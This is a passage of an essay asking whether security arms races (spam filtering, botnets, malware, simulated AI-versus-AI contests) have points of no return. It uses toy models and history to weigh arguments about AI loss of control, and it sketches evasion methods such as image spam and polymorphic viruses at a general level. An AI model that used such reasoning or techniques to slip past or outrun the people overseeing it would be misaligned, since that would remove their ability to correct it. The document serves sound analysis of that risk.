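# Do security arms races have points of no return, or does the advantage swing back?

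## When a contest swings back and when it cannot

In a security arms race, an attacker keeps looking for ways past a protection, and a defender keeps repairing or replacing it. The contests over email spam, malware, software flaws, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs) and payment fraud have each run for more than twenty years, and people still send and filter spam.

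Many arguments about advanced AI describe a contest in which the advantage does not swing back. They concern loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and they often assume that people would get only one chance. People who have watched spam filters fail and recover may find that hard to believe, while those who take the argument seriously may answer that spam is a poor guide because no spammer could ever stop engineers from writing a new filter. Who is right depends on what lets a losing side recover. Older contests offer a good deal of evidence about that, but it is easy to misread because people often mean different things when they say that attackers or defenders are "winning".

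### Who is ahead

An advantage is how far one side is ahead on a stated measure, and the choice of measure can change which side is ahead. A hypothetical company faces 1,000 attacks in one year and stops all but 10, then faces 10,000 the next year and stops all but 50. The share of attacks that succeed halves, from 1% to 0.5%, but the number that succeed rises fivefold. If the average successful attack costs the company $1,000 in the first year and only $100 in the second, because staff notice break-ins sooner, total damage falls from $10,000 to $5,000. But if the company doubled its security budget from $20,000 to $40,000 to achieve this, the combined cost of damage and defence rises from $30,000 to $45,000. The company therefore does better in the second year on the share of attacks that succeed and on total damage, but worse on the number of successful attacks and on combined cost.

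The number of attempted attacks is probably the weakest measure of which side has the advantage, though it is often the easiest to collect. Attackers may make more attempts because they are doing well, or because so few succeed that they need to make more. The offence-defence balance compares the cost of attacking successfully with the cost of preventing it, so it includes spending on both sides, and investment by either side can shift it.

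Denial-of-service attacks flood a network with traffic until it can no longer serve its users. In *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020) point out that the number of large attacks of this kind and the spread of their sizes barely changed over time, although both sides kept changing their methods. They conclude that "defensive gains are relative and transient". That may well be right, but a steady count doesn't show whether defenders withstood nearly all of the attacks or nearly none. Their other example is stronger evidence. It is Mirai, a botnet, which is a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely. The number of machines in it rose before an attack, fell sharply as defenders repelled the attack, and rose again as the botnet's operators adapted.

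Mirai's collapse and regrowth is a swing, meaning a change in which side is ahead, or a marked narrowing of the lead, followed by a response from the other side. Other changes are one-way drift, a steady change in favour of one side on one method of attack or defence that never reverses. Once computers are fast enough to try every key of a cipher with short keys, they stay fast enough, so that cipher can never keep a secret again. The wider contest can still swing, because the defender can move to a longer key.

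### What can be lost for good

A point of no return is a state after which the losing side cannot recover by any means available to it. Those means include paying more, replacing the broken method, calling in the police, and rebuilding from a trusted fallback (a clean copy, separate system or outside authority that the attacker has not reached). A defender who is far behind but still has one of these options has not passed the point of no return.

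Permanent loss can affect a single victim, a method of defence or the whole contest. A person can lose their savings for good, and a firm can close after an attack. A method can fail for good, as the short cipher did, while the people who relied on it switch to another. A whole contest can end if no defender anywhere has the means to resume it. Permanent losses of victims and methods are common, but by themselves they are weak evidence about whether the contest can end. A contest that never ends may still ruin many people.

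Practitioners tend to look at the contest as a whole. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, argues in *The Eternal Cycle of Cybersecurity* that defenders should aim for equilibrium rather than "winning." Criminals began renting out ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and this made attacks cheaper. Defenders invested in backups, and attackers then turned to stealing data and extorting its owners. Zeltser thinks a defender who blocks every attack is spending too much, though he grants that individual participants can still suffer losses. This is reasonable economics as long as somebody can absorb the losses and other firms and users remain afterwards. The argument does not help when there is only one defender and nobody to replace it, because losing that defender would mean losing the contest. Warnings about loss of control over AI are mostly about such a case.

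### A toy model

A small piece of arithmetic helps to separate a contest that corrects itself from one that does not. It is an illustration and rests on no data. Let *g* be the attacker's lead, so that a positive number means the attacker is ahead, a negative one means the defender is ahead, and zero is parity. Each round of moves and countermoves multiplies the lead by a fixed number *r*. Starting from a lead of 1:

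| Multiplier *r* | Lead in successive rounds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | The gap closes |
| −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25 | The lead changes hands and fades |
| 1.2 | 1, 1.2, 1.44 | The lead runs away |

When *r* is 0.5 or −0.5, the contest is self-correcting because the side that falls behind responds strongly enough to close the gap. If *r* is negative, that side overshoots and takes the lead for a while. When *r* is 1.2, the contest is self-reinforcing because the side that is ahead gains the means to get further ahead. For example, a successful thief can buy better tools.

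Neither self-correcting case produces the endless back-and-forth that people associate with security. The swings in the second row die out. They would stay the same size only if *r* were exactly −1, and no real contest would stay at that value for long. Swings therefore last only if something outside the rule, such as a new invention, keeps pushing the lead away from zero. Spam and malware have had many such inventions.

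Now suppose *r* depends on the size of the lead, with *r* = 0.5 while the lead is below 2 and *r* = 1.2 above it. A lead of 1.9 shrinks to 0.95 in the next round. A lead of 2.1 grows to 2.52 and then to 3.02. Because the two leads are almost equal at the start, the people in these contests would have little warning of whether the lead was about to shrink or grow.

Someone who had watched a thousand recoveries in this world, all from leads of 1.9 or less, would know that any threshold lies above 1.9, but not whether it is at 2, at 200 or nowhere. Likewise, the long record of spam, which optimists cite, doesn't show that a side could recover from a larger lead than those already seen. A pessimist would still have to give a reason to think that a threshold exists and that the next contest could cross it.

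The same arithmetic also implies that a defender who could recover from each setback alone can still lose if they come in quick succession. A single invention that adds 1.1 to the attacker's lead is harmless, because the lead halves each round, falling to 0.55 and then to 0.28. But if an invention of that size arrives every round, the lead grows from 1.1 to 1.65, 1.93 and then 2.06, and the fourth invention pushes it past the point of no return.

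After the lead crosses the threshold, something outside the rule might still push it back down, such as a government raid or a complete rebuild from clean copies. At a lead of 2.52, the defender needs a push of just over 0.52 to get back below the threshold. Three rounds later the lead is 4.35, and the push has to exceed 2.35. The contest reaches a point of no return when the required push is larger than any the defender can still make.

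### The Red Queen

The best-known account of contests that never settle comes from biology. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published a study of how long groups of related species last in the fossil record. As Solé (2022) recounts in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, Van Valen found that the members of a group tended to die out at a constant rate, however long they had already existed. Of N₀ species at the start, N₀e^(−λt) remain after time t, where λ is the extinction rate, the same formula as for radioactive decay. Old lineages were no safer than new ones, although natural selection might be expected to have made them so. Van Valen's explanation was that the species around them were improving too. A predator that becomes faster has an advantage over its prey, but loses it once the prey becomes faster or harder to see. This explanation is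 called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place.

In biology, predation and parasitism have continued without a break while almost every species involved has died out. People who call cybersecurity a Red Queen race usually mean only that the contest goes on forever, which leaves out these permanent losses. Solé cites an estimate that about 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. Van Valen found that species that had already survived a long time were no less likely to go extinct.

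Other researchers soon questioned the law of constant extinction, though Solé describes it as consistent with the data for some well-preserved groups. In *Reining in the Red Queen*, Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013) built a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three adapted continuously in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. So opponents can end up racing perpetually, but this isn't a safe default assumption.

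In *Running with the Red Queen*, Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014) sort evolutionary contests by how the opponents' traits interact. Where a parasite must closely match its host, rare hosts do well until they become common and parasites catch up with them, so the advantage passes from type to type. Where the outcome depends on which side has more of something, such as toxin against resistance to toxin, both sides escalate in one direction. This escalation may settle at a stable level, drive one species extinct, or reverse if extreme traits become too great a burden to maintain. In a chase, the victim keeps evolving new traits and the exploiter evolves to catch up.

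The same two opponents can move between these patterns. In laboratory cultures of a bacterium and a virus that infects it, resistance and infectivity both rose for a long period, then stopped rising, and different types merely replaced one another. Brockhurst and colleagues attribute the change to the accumulating burden of resistance, which weakened the bacteria's ability to escalate further. In soil, where nutrients are scarce and resistance is a greater burden, the escalation never took place. The size of the burden seems to have decided whether there was a race or a cycle. Even cycles may not last. *Eco-evolutionary cycles in a matching type predator-prey interaction* (2026) adds competition within species to a predator-prey model, and the cycles then die away, much as the swings do in the toy model when *r* is −0.5.

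### Simulated attackers and defenders

In computer simulations, researchers can stop one side from adapting, which nobody can do with real criminals. Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, trained two sides against each other by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Four defenders moved sideways along the bottom of a grid ten lanes wide and thirty tiles deep. The attacker spent a limited supply of energy sending units down the lanes, choosing the speed, strength and other traits of each. A game ended when a unit reached the defenders' edge or any defender died. The defenders could only hold out, so their performance was measured by how long they survived.

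After 500 games of training, the defenders lasted 83 time steps on average, against 19 when both sides acted at random. Survival rose during training, with repeated dips, which Hill links to new attacker tactics. When the attacker sent units down both edges of the board at once, the defenders learned to spread out. The attacker responded to the spread-out defence by shielding a dangerous unit behind a tough one in the same lane, and the defenders then learned to gather and concentrate their fire. The published curve is a drawing of the typical pattern and does not plot any one run, so the size and timing of the dips are weak evidence. The averages are more reliable because they come from 100 separate runs.

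Then Hill trained each side against an opponent that acted at random and never learned. Defenders lasted 216 steps. They spread out in 13% of games and concentrated their fire in 9%, compared with 93% and 81% for defenders facing a learning attacker. An attacker facing random defenders won in 14 steps and rarely used its two main tactics. The side that could learn gained a large lead and stopped developing, because crude methods were enough. Its lead would be a bad guide to how it would do against an opponent that had started to adapt.

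A side that stands still does not necessarily lose. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) reports contests between teams of AI language models following written rules, which an automated search revised from one generation to the next. In one experiment, the defending team kept the same rules for 30 generations while the attacking team's rules evolved. The attackers never got ahead. They trailed by 0.27 points on average and came closest in generation 10, when they were 0.08 behind. In an arms race within the same study, the defenders led at first, the attackers caught up, and the two then swung back and forth near parity. Each figure rests on few test runs, and the attackers' search had a limited budget, so the fixed-rules experiment shows little more than that a good enough fixed defence can outlast a weak search for ways around it.

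In simulations, the advantage sometimes swings back because a program that trains only against its latest opponent can lose the ability to beat earlier ones, so old tricks work again. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write successive programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. They counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When each new program had to face as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the last one, the number of cycles fell by 77%. The programs also did better in later rounds against human-written opponents they had never met. So mutual adaptation can produce lasting progress, and a defender who keeps old protections on while adding new ones should see fewer swings.

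Two features of these experiments limit what they can show about permanent loss. The first is how researchers handle a familiar failure that O'Reilly and colleagues call disengagement, in which one side becomes so strong that the other can make no progress, because every variation it tries fails equally badly. This is the closest thing in a simulation to crossing the threshold in the toy model. Researchers treat it as a fault and have devised remedies, such as keeping archives of earlier opponents, so published runs may show more recovery than unassisted contests would. The second is that the game resets after each loss. Hill's defenders lost every game they played, but they started each new one with no damage from the last and kept everything they had learned.

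### When capability carries over

Take away the fresh start and the picture changes. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model a race in which each side's gains carry over into the next period. They are Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, and their subject is attacks on financial firms that rely on AI agents. Write *a* for the attacker's capability and *P* for the defender's stock of prevention, meaning the weaknesses already removed or hardened. The two change over time as follows:

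da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa

The attacker's capability grows at rate μ and decays at rate δ, and prevention slows the growth, with θ measuring how strongly. The defender adds prevention at a steady rate π, while the attacker opens up new weaknesses at rate ξ per unit of capability. The race has one balance point with both sides active, and it is unstable, so a small disturbance pushes the race away from it. A race that starts with low capability and strong prevention ends in containment, and the danger shrinks towards zero. If it starts with high capability and weak prevention, the stock of prevention runs out in a finite time and the attacker's capability then grows unchecked. The early position decides which outcome occurs, and the lead does not swing back afterwards.

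The result depends heavily on the constant rate π. Defenders in this model spend the same amount whether they are safe or close to ruin, so the model leaves out the stronger response from the losing side that makes a contest self-correcting. If spending on prevention rose with the attacker's capability, and rose faster than the attacker opened new weaknesses, prevention would grow without limit and the runaway region would disappear. If that spending had a ceiling, the region would return. How strongly a defender can still respond once it is badly behind therefore matters more than whether a feedback loop exists.

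Nagaraj and Lee also give a reason why the historical record might contain only recoveries. Criminals carried out most known cyberattacks, and the financial system absorbed these attacks without lasting damage. Criminals who want money have reason to avoid targets whose failure would bring down a whole system, since the retaliation would be severe and the extra profit small. An attacker who wants such a collapse may cause no incidents before it. If so, more years of data on ordinary incidents would not help locate the threshold. The parameters in their model are illustrative, and the results depend most on the growth rate of attackers' capability, which they leave to others to estimate.

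## Email spam and spam filters

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually an advertisement or a fraud. Spammers are the kind of attacker Nagaraj and Lee had in mind, because they want money and would lose their business if email collapsed. Spammers and filter writers have been responding to each other since the mid-1990s, and their contest is unusually well documented. But most of the records show how much spam people send, which can rise while the amount reaching inboxes falls.

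### Open relays and word lists

Early email ran on a network whose users mostly trusted one another, and many mail servers were open relays, which pass on messages from anyone to anyone. In the mid-1990s, a bulk mailer could send one message and a long list of addresses to a stranger's open relay, which then sent out all the copies and appeared to be their source. By 1998 about a tenth of all email was spam. Server owners responded by closing their relays and sharing lists of the ones still open. This took years, because spammers needed only a few open relays, so nearly every owner had to act.

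Spammers still had the advantage in 2002, when a large number of unprotected machines came online in Asia, mainly in Korea and China. Fawcett recounts in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that spam surged around the world and some internet providers briefly blocked all email from certain Asian countries. This kept out spam but also produced a great many false positives, which are legitimate messages that a filter mistakes for spam.

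The first filters looked for telltale words. Early spam often had a subject line such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", so a single rule could remove much of it. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that searching for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. He spent about six months adding such rules, but the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

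### Bayesian filters

Graham then switched to a Bayesian filter, which starts from mail that its user has already sorted. Let *b* be the number of times a word occurs in *B* spam messages, and *g* the number of times it occurs in *G* legitimate ones. The filter estimates the probability that a message containing the word is spam:

p = (b/B) / (b/B + 2g/G)

Graham doubled each word's count in legitimate mail to reduce false positives. A word that occurs 200 times in 4,000 spam messages and 10 times in 4,000 legitimate ones therefore gets a spam probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or about 0.91.

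To score a whole message, the filter combines the probabilities of its words. For two words the rule is:

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" had 0.99. The product of the two is 0.9603, and the product of their complements is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. Without other evidence, a message containing both words has a 0.9603 / 0.9606 chance of being spam, or 99.97%. This calculation treats the words as independent evidence, which they hardly are, but it worked well in practice. Graham's filter used the fifteen words in a message whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5, and treated the message as spam if their combined probability was above 0.9.

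Innocent words also affect the score. If the second word has a probability of 0.01, as the names of some programming languages did in Graham's mail, the score drops from 0.97 to about 0.25 and the message gets through. A spammer who knew which words each recipient's friends use could add them to beat the filter, but those words differ from person to person.

Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones, though the test was favourable because he had both trained and tested the filter on his own mail. Two groups had already presented Bayesian filters at a conference in 1998, and Graham noted in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that the better one caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Hardly anyone would accept losing one legitimate message in 86, so defenders had the right method for about four years before they had a version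 that people would use.

In less than a year, by the summer of 2003, spammers were responding with messages written specifically to get past Bayesian filters. Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, found that most of their tricks did nothing or backfired. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because people don't write "V1agra" in legitimate email. The random dictionary words that spammers added were mostly neutral. His filter still caught over 99.7% of his spam. The defenders were ahead at that point, although *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, a reply to his first essay, had predicted that spammers would defeat even filters trained by each individual user.

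Engineers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, tracked how often spammers used particular tricks. In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail disguised ordinary letters as numeric codes. Such codes are rare in legitimate mail and easy to detect, and by 2004 the trick had vanished. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with invisible tags rose from 7% to 15%. Some new filtering techniques worked well on stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of their release.

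Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks older. But when researchers tested old and new filters on both old and new mail, the newer mail was no harder to filter. This looks more like the cycles Brockhurst and colleagues describe, where a type does well while it is rare, than like an escalation in which spam gets steadily harder to stop.

### Spam as a picture

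Graham had listed pictures among the failed tricks, because the code that displayed them identified the message as spam. From 2005, spammers got pictures past filters by putting the sales pitch into an image, adding harmless text for the filter to read, and using software to alter a few dots or the border in every copy so that no two matched. IronPort, a company that sold filters, found that image spam grew from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 12% a year later, and that about 78% of it passed through older filters, according to ClickZ's *New Image-Based Spam*. *Image spam grows to 20 percent of spam* (2006) reported that IronPort put image spam's share at 21% by late July 2006.

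Defenders first collected fingerprints of known spam images and used software that reads text in pictures. Spammers responded by adding random noise to the images, much like the noise in CAPTCHAs. Biggio and Roli (2017) recount in *Wild Patterns* that researchers then trained classifiers on the general look of spam images, and that image spam later declined. According to Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007), it peaked at nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007 and fell to 14.5% in June. The decline followed about a year and a half of growth.

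Spammers moved the picture into an attached PDF file. According to Symantec figures quoted in eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*, PDF spam appeared in force in June 2007, peaked at nearly 20% of spam, and fell below 1% by the end of August. This time the swing took about three months. The security firm Sophos measured a peak of nearly 30% on 7 August, according to Computerworld's *PDF spam levels plummet*. Some of the decline may have come from readers who stopped falling for the stock tips in the files, rather than from filters.

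Old spamming tricks can return. IBM found that image spam made up less than 10% of each week's spam for nearly five years, then came back in large bursts in December 2013. A provider that had retired its image detectors to save money would have had to start again, as the programs in the Core War experiment did when they trained only against their latest opponent.

### Blocklists and botnets

A filter that analyzes the text of messages has to handle every new way of disguising spam. Mail servers can avoid this problem by using a blocklist, a shared list of internet addresses that have recently sent spam, and refusing any connection from an address on it. In the mid-2000s, most lists updated about once an hour, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before it was listed.

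Botnets gave spammers a better way around the lists. From 2003, spammers rented hijacked home computers, which one operator offered for $3 a month each, and spread their mail over so many addresses that few sent enough to stand out. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007) reports that spam volume rose by more than 163% after a wave of botnets began in September 2006. In November 2006, Palant argued in *What happened to the promised spam solution* that botnets had made checks on the sender's address almost irrelevant, and that random text and images were getting past Bayesian filters.

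Five years later, address checks were stopping most spam. *The Economics of Spam* (2012), by the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, reports that 88% of all email in 2010 was spam, and that in 2011 Yahoo used a blocklist to reject 80% of the mail sent to it. Some internet providers had stopped home computers from sending mail directly. Large webmail companies could also pool data from hundreds of millions of accounts and act quickly on a new bad address.

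Users supplied much of that information by pressing a "spam" button, and by 2007 Hotmail was also asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message. Spammers responded by opening accounts, sometimes paying people to solve the CAPTCHAs on the sign-up page. They sent spam to these accounts and marked it "not spam". A provider can give less weight to votes from new or suspicious accounts, but then it needs a second filter to decide which accounts to trust.

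Botnets suffered their sharpest setback in March 2011, when Microsoft used a court order to seize the servers that sent instructions to Rustock, one of the largest. Spam worldwide fell by about a third, according to Rao and Reiley. No improvement in filtering had cut the amount sent so quickly. In the toy model, the seizure was a push from outside the rule. It depended on a court that the spammers did not control and on servers that the police could reach.

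Criminals partly rebuilt their botnets in North America. The region's share of the world's spam had dropped to 2% in 2011 after the shutdowns, but *Spam Evolution 2012*, by the Russian security company Kaspersky, puts it at 15.8% the next year. Kaspersky suggests that the large number of computers there attracted botnet owners, though total spam still kept falling.

### What spam costs

Rao and Reiley put the yearly cost of spam at about $20 billion and spammers' revenue at about $200 million, so spammers did roughly $100 of harm for every dollar they took in. In a passage quoted by New Statesman, they say this cost is worldwide and includes lost time, important messages missed in the junk folder, filtering services and extra servers. Mail systems needed more than five times the capacity they would have without spam.

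These estimates are uncertain. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), the economist Joshua Gans points out that about $14 billion of the total is the value of users' time, assuming 5 seconds a message and $25 an hour. People he asked thought 1 second was closer, which would reduce this part to $2.8 billion. Adding Rao and Reiley's $6.5 billion for technology gives $9.3 billion, or about $47 of harm per dollar of revenue. Gans also notes that the technology spending is income for security firms, which have little reason to want to end spam permanently.

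Defenders withstood an offence-defence balance that looks terrible for them, even at $47, because the costs fell on a huge number of people and firms who could go on paying them. Spammers earned little, so a filter that halved the number of messages getting through could ruin many of them. A cost ratio alone is therefore weak evidence of which side will give up first.

Rao and Reiley also estimate that if firms had not invested in filtering, users would have received 100 times as much spam, at a cost of more than $1 trillion. They warn against taking this literally, because few people would have gone on using email. So there may well have been a point of no return, after which email would no longer have been a popular medium, but email did not reach it because defenders kept spending on filters.

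### Spam sent and spam received

Economists and programmers disagreed about how better filters would affect the amount of spam. Graham expected them to reduce it. He wrote that spammers got at best 15 responses per million messages, so even a small fall in the response rate would drive some out of business. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, from the late 2000s, argues that better filters would increase spam, because spammers compete with one another for readers' attention. When a filter blocks nearly all spam, the occasional message that gets through arrives in an uncluttered inbox and is more likely to get a response, which gives spammers a reason to send more.

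Both effects are plausible, and the balance between them may have changed. Clearing a crowded inbox makes each surviving message more valuable, but once the inbox is nearly clean, blocking still more spam adds little to the value of the rest and only reduces their number. Spam did grow during the first decade of good filters. It has since shrunk, as Kaspersky's yearly figures show:

| Year | Spam as a share of all email | Spam per 100 legitimate messages |
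|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 85.2% | 576 |
| 2010 | 82.2% | 462 |
| 2011 | 80.3% | 408 |
| 2012 | 72.1% | 258 |
| 2016 | 58.31% | 140 |
| 2018 | 52.48% | 110 |
| 2019 | 56.51% | 130 |
| 2020 | 50.37% | 101 |
| 2022 | 48.63% | 95 |
| 2025 | 44.99% | 82 |

The first figure comes from a company statement that SCCyberworld's *Spam in 2011 less is more dangerous* (2012) reprints, and the last from Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. The others come from *Spam Evolution 2012* and Kaspersky's reports on 2016, 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022. The right-hand column is calculated from the share and shows the change better, because a share near 90% barely moves when spam falls. If spam makes up 88% of email and its volume drops by a third, as it did after the Rustock seizure, its share only falls to 83%.

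Other firms' figures can't extend this series because the firms have different customers, and some may leave out mail that a blocklist has already rejected. Symantec put spam at 90% of email in July 2010, according to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*, while Kaspersky's average for that year was 82.2%. Symantec's figure means 9 spam messages for each legitimate one, and Kaspersky's means fewer than 5. Microsoft once reported 97%. Symantec's own figures also vary widely, rising from 68% in November 2008 to 90% and then falling to 70.5% in 2011.

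Kaspersky, which sells spam filters, gives them most of the credit for the decline in spam up to 2012. By its account, nearly every email service had a filter by then, and filters typically caught at least 98% of spam. But it also attributes part of the decline to cheaper advertising elsewhere, which has nothing to do with defence. At $150 per million messages, spam cost an advertiser at least $4.45 per click, against about $0.10 on Facebook. Many sellers of legal goods switched, but fraudsters couldn't, and the share of email carrying malicious attachments hardly fell that year. The remaining spam was probably more harmful on average, which a count of messages doesn't show.

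Whether Bill Gates was wrong about spam also depends on whether we count spam sent or spam received. In January 2004 Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. He was relying on ways to verify senders and on small fees for sending email, according to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*. In Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*, a Microsoft spokesman made the milder prediction that spam would fall to "a very manageable level". Spam was about 60% of email at the time.

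The forecast failed badly if judged by the amount of spam sent, and Cluley mocked it in *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* when Microsoft published its 97% figure. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* judges Gates by the inbox instead and finds that he was right, because filters had kept junk mail at a tolerable level. Palant thought in 2006 that his own inbox had got much worse. On balance, the milder version of the forecast holds up, at least for users of large services. But the fees were never introduced, and sender verification was still too patchy in 2006 to explain this.

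### Proving who sent a message

The original email system lets a sender write any name and address in the "From" line. Engineers have since added three checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server attaches a digital signature that the receiver can verify. DMARC checks that the domain verified by SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

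Sender authentication can confirm which domain a message came from without showing that the message is honest. When Microsoft released Sender ID, a relative of SPF, in 2004, spammers at first used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and authenticated their mail from them. The benefit came later, as filters built up a record of each domain's behaviour and spammers could no longer exploit another domain's good record by forging its address.

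DKIM appeared in 2006, but Kaspersky writes that providers gave it much weight only around 2010 to 2012. Spammers then began forging signatures, because many companies used 512-bit keys that had become fairly easy to break. After *Wired* described the weakness in 2012, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft moved to keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits. The 512-bit key, like the short cipher key in the opening section, will never be secure again, but defenders lost very little by abandoning it.

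In February 2024 Gmail and Yahoo made these checks compulsory for bulk senders. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts must now use all three, offer one-click unsubscribe for marketing mail, and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. This requirement came nearly twenty years after the first standards. Defenders moved slowly because rejecting unverified mail too early would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

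Some attackers have responded by having trusted companies send their messages for them. In one method Kaspersky describes, a fraudster creates a survey in Google Forms, writes the scam into its description, and fills it in using the victim's email address. Google then emails the victim a notification, which looks authentic to most spam filters because it comes from Google's own servers. Kaspersky found similar abuse of Google Calendar, Google Groups, YouTube comments and invitations from OpenAI. This is displacement, the movement of attacks to a weaker channel after defenders have protected another. Google and OpenAI are in the best position to respond, since they can change what a stranger may put into a notification.

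### Spam written by AI

In 2003 Graham thought that rewriting spam in ordinary language was the only strategy likely to beat his filter. Spammers' software could misspell words or insert random ones, but he wrote that rewriting a sales pitch "would take AI". Spammers can now use language models to send every recipient a differently worded message in good grammar, which defeats filters that look for repeated text and removes the mistakes that many readers relied on to spot spam.

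This should have caused a flood of spam if filters depended mainly on wording, but Kaspersky's figures for 2025 show none. Spam's share of email fell by 2.28 percentage points over the year, although it climbed to 52.87% in November. The company's software blocked about 145 million malicious attachments, 19 million more than in 2024 but fewer than the 184 million in 2020 or the 166 million in 2022. It also stopped 554 million attempts to open fraudulent links, with no major spikes. The United States banned sales of Kaspersky's products in 2024, so recent counts probably come from a different mix of customers.

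These numbers are weaker evidence that filters have remained effective. They cover the messages people sent and the attacks Kaspersky blocked, regardless of who or what wrote them, and the count of blocked attacks excludes any message that fooled both the filter and the reader.

There is still fair reason to expect mass-mailed AI spam to struggle to get past filters. Much of a modern filter's evidence is the sender's address and record, the links, and the pattern of sending, and better prose changes none of these. When Yahoo rejected 80% of its mail by blocklist, the wording of those messages made no difference. Graham suggested in 2003 that filters should concentrate on links, because spammers would find them hardest to change. Most of the tricks Kaspersky singled out in 2025 involve the sender's reputation or the links. Attackers exploited Google's reputation and hid web links and payment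 addresses in QR codes, a new form of image spam.

That reasoning is much weaker for spear phishing, in which a fraudster uses personal details to target a few chosen people. A small mailing gives a filter few copies to compare and few complaints to learn from, as Kaspersky warned in 2012. The labour of writing to each victim used to limit such attacks, and language models remove much of it. If AI gives attackers a lasting lead in email, the first sign will probably be more money lost to persuasive messages, while spam's share of email stays about the same.

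### The advantage of size

Fighting spam also helped concentrate email in a few large providers. According to Rao and Reiley, the three largest webmail providers, Yahoo, Microsoft and Google, grew from 55% of the market in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. They attribute this partly to filtering, because a large provider learns about each attack sooner. Suppose a spammer writes to one million inboxes chosen at random from a billion. A provider that hosts 300 million of the billion receives about 300,000 copies, and complaints about the first few hundred can protect its other users. A company that runs its own server for 1,000 people receives one copy on average, so it has no other copies to compare it with.

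Better filtering attracts users, whose votes improve the filtering further. It is hard to say how much of the rise from 55% to 85% this explains. In the same years, the large providers were offering far more free storage than most people were used to, and phones began to come with those providers' accounts built in. Small providers could also buy filtering from specialist firms, and if Kaspersky is right that nearly every service caught at least 98% of spam by 2012, few customers had to switch to avoid large amounts of it. Still, a service that catches 98% delivers twice as much spam as one that catches 99%, and people notice the difference. Spam probably contributed to the concentration but wasn't the main cause. Rao and Reiley's market shares cover only webmail and don't show how much each factor contributed.

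The case for a point of no return is stronger for sending mail than for receiving it. A new server has no record of sending legitimate mail, and its internet address may still be on a blocklist because of a previous user. If Gmail rejects its messages, the owner can't reach a large share of email users and may have nobody to appeal to. The owner can pay an established company to deliver the mail, but that means depending on another large firm.

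*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* warned that defenders might one day give in and require payment or prior arrangement before delivery, which would end free, anonymous and neutral email. That hasn't happened. Strangers can still write to each other without permission, and people with enough skill and patience can still run their own mail servers. But between 2009 and 2025, while the amount of spam per legitimate message fell about sevenfold by Kaspersky's count, the conditions for getting mail accepted only became stricter. The large providers have little reason to relax them, because spammers would be the first to take advantage.

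## Malware and antivirus software

Malware is software that acts against the interests of the person whose computer it runs on. It includes viruses, which copy themselves into other programs, worms, which spread between machines on their own, and ransomware. The botnets that sent so much spam were mostly home computers infected with malware. A spam filter's failure usually wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but when an antivirus program fails, the attacker may take over the machine and can then switch the program off or falsify its reports. Defenders have recovered from many such failures since the late 1980s, partly by improving detection and partly by keeping clean copies that the malware could not reach.

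### Signatures and self-changing viruses

The first antivirus programs searched files for signatures, which are sequences of bytes that occur in a known piece of malware and, ideally, nowhere else. Analysts run a captured sample on an isolated machine to learn what it does, pick out a distinctive sequence and send it to every customer. According to course notes from Rutgers University, scanning for signatures is fast, rarely flags a legitimate file and identifies the exact malware. But somebody has to capture the malware first, so this method can't protect its earliest victims.

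The method also fails if the bytes change from copy to copy. Different instructions can have the same effect. To set a processor register to zero, for example, a programmer can load the number 0 into it or subtract the register from itself, and the two instructions consist of different bytes. A polymorphic virus carries an engine that makes such substitutions each time it spreads. If it has 20 places where it can choose between two equivalent instructions, it can take 2²⁰ forms, or about a million. Many viruses also encrypt most of their code with a new key in each copy. Only the short decryption routine then stays the same, and the engine can rewrite that too.

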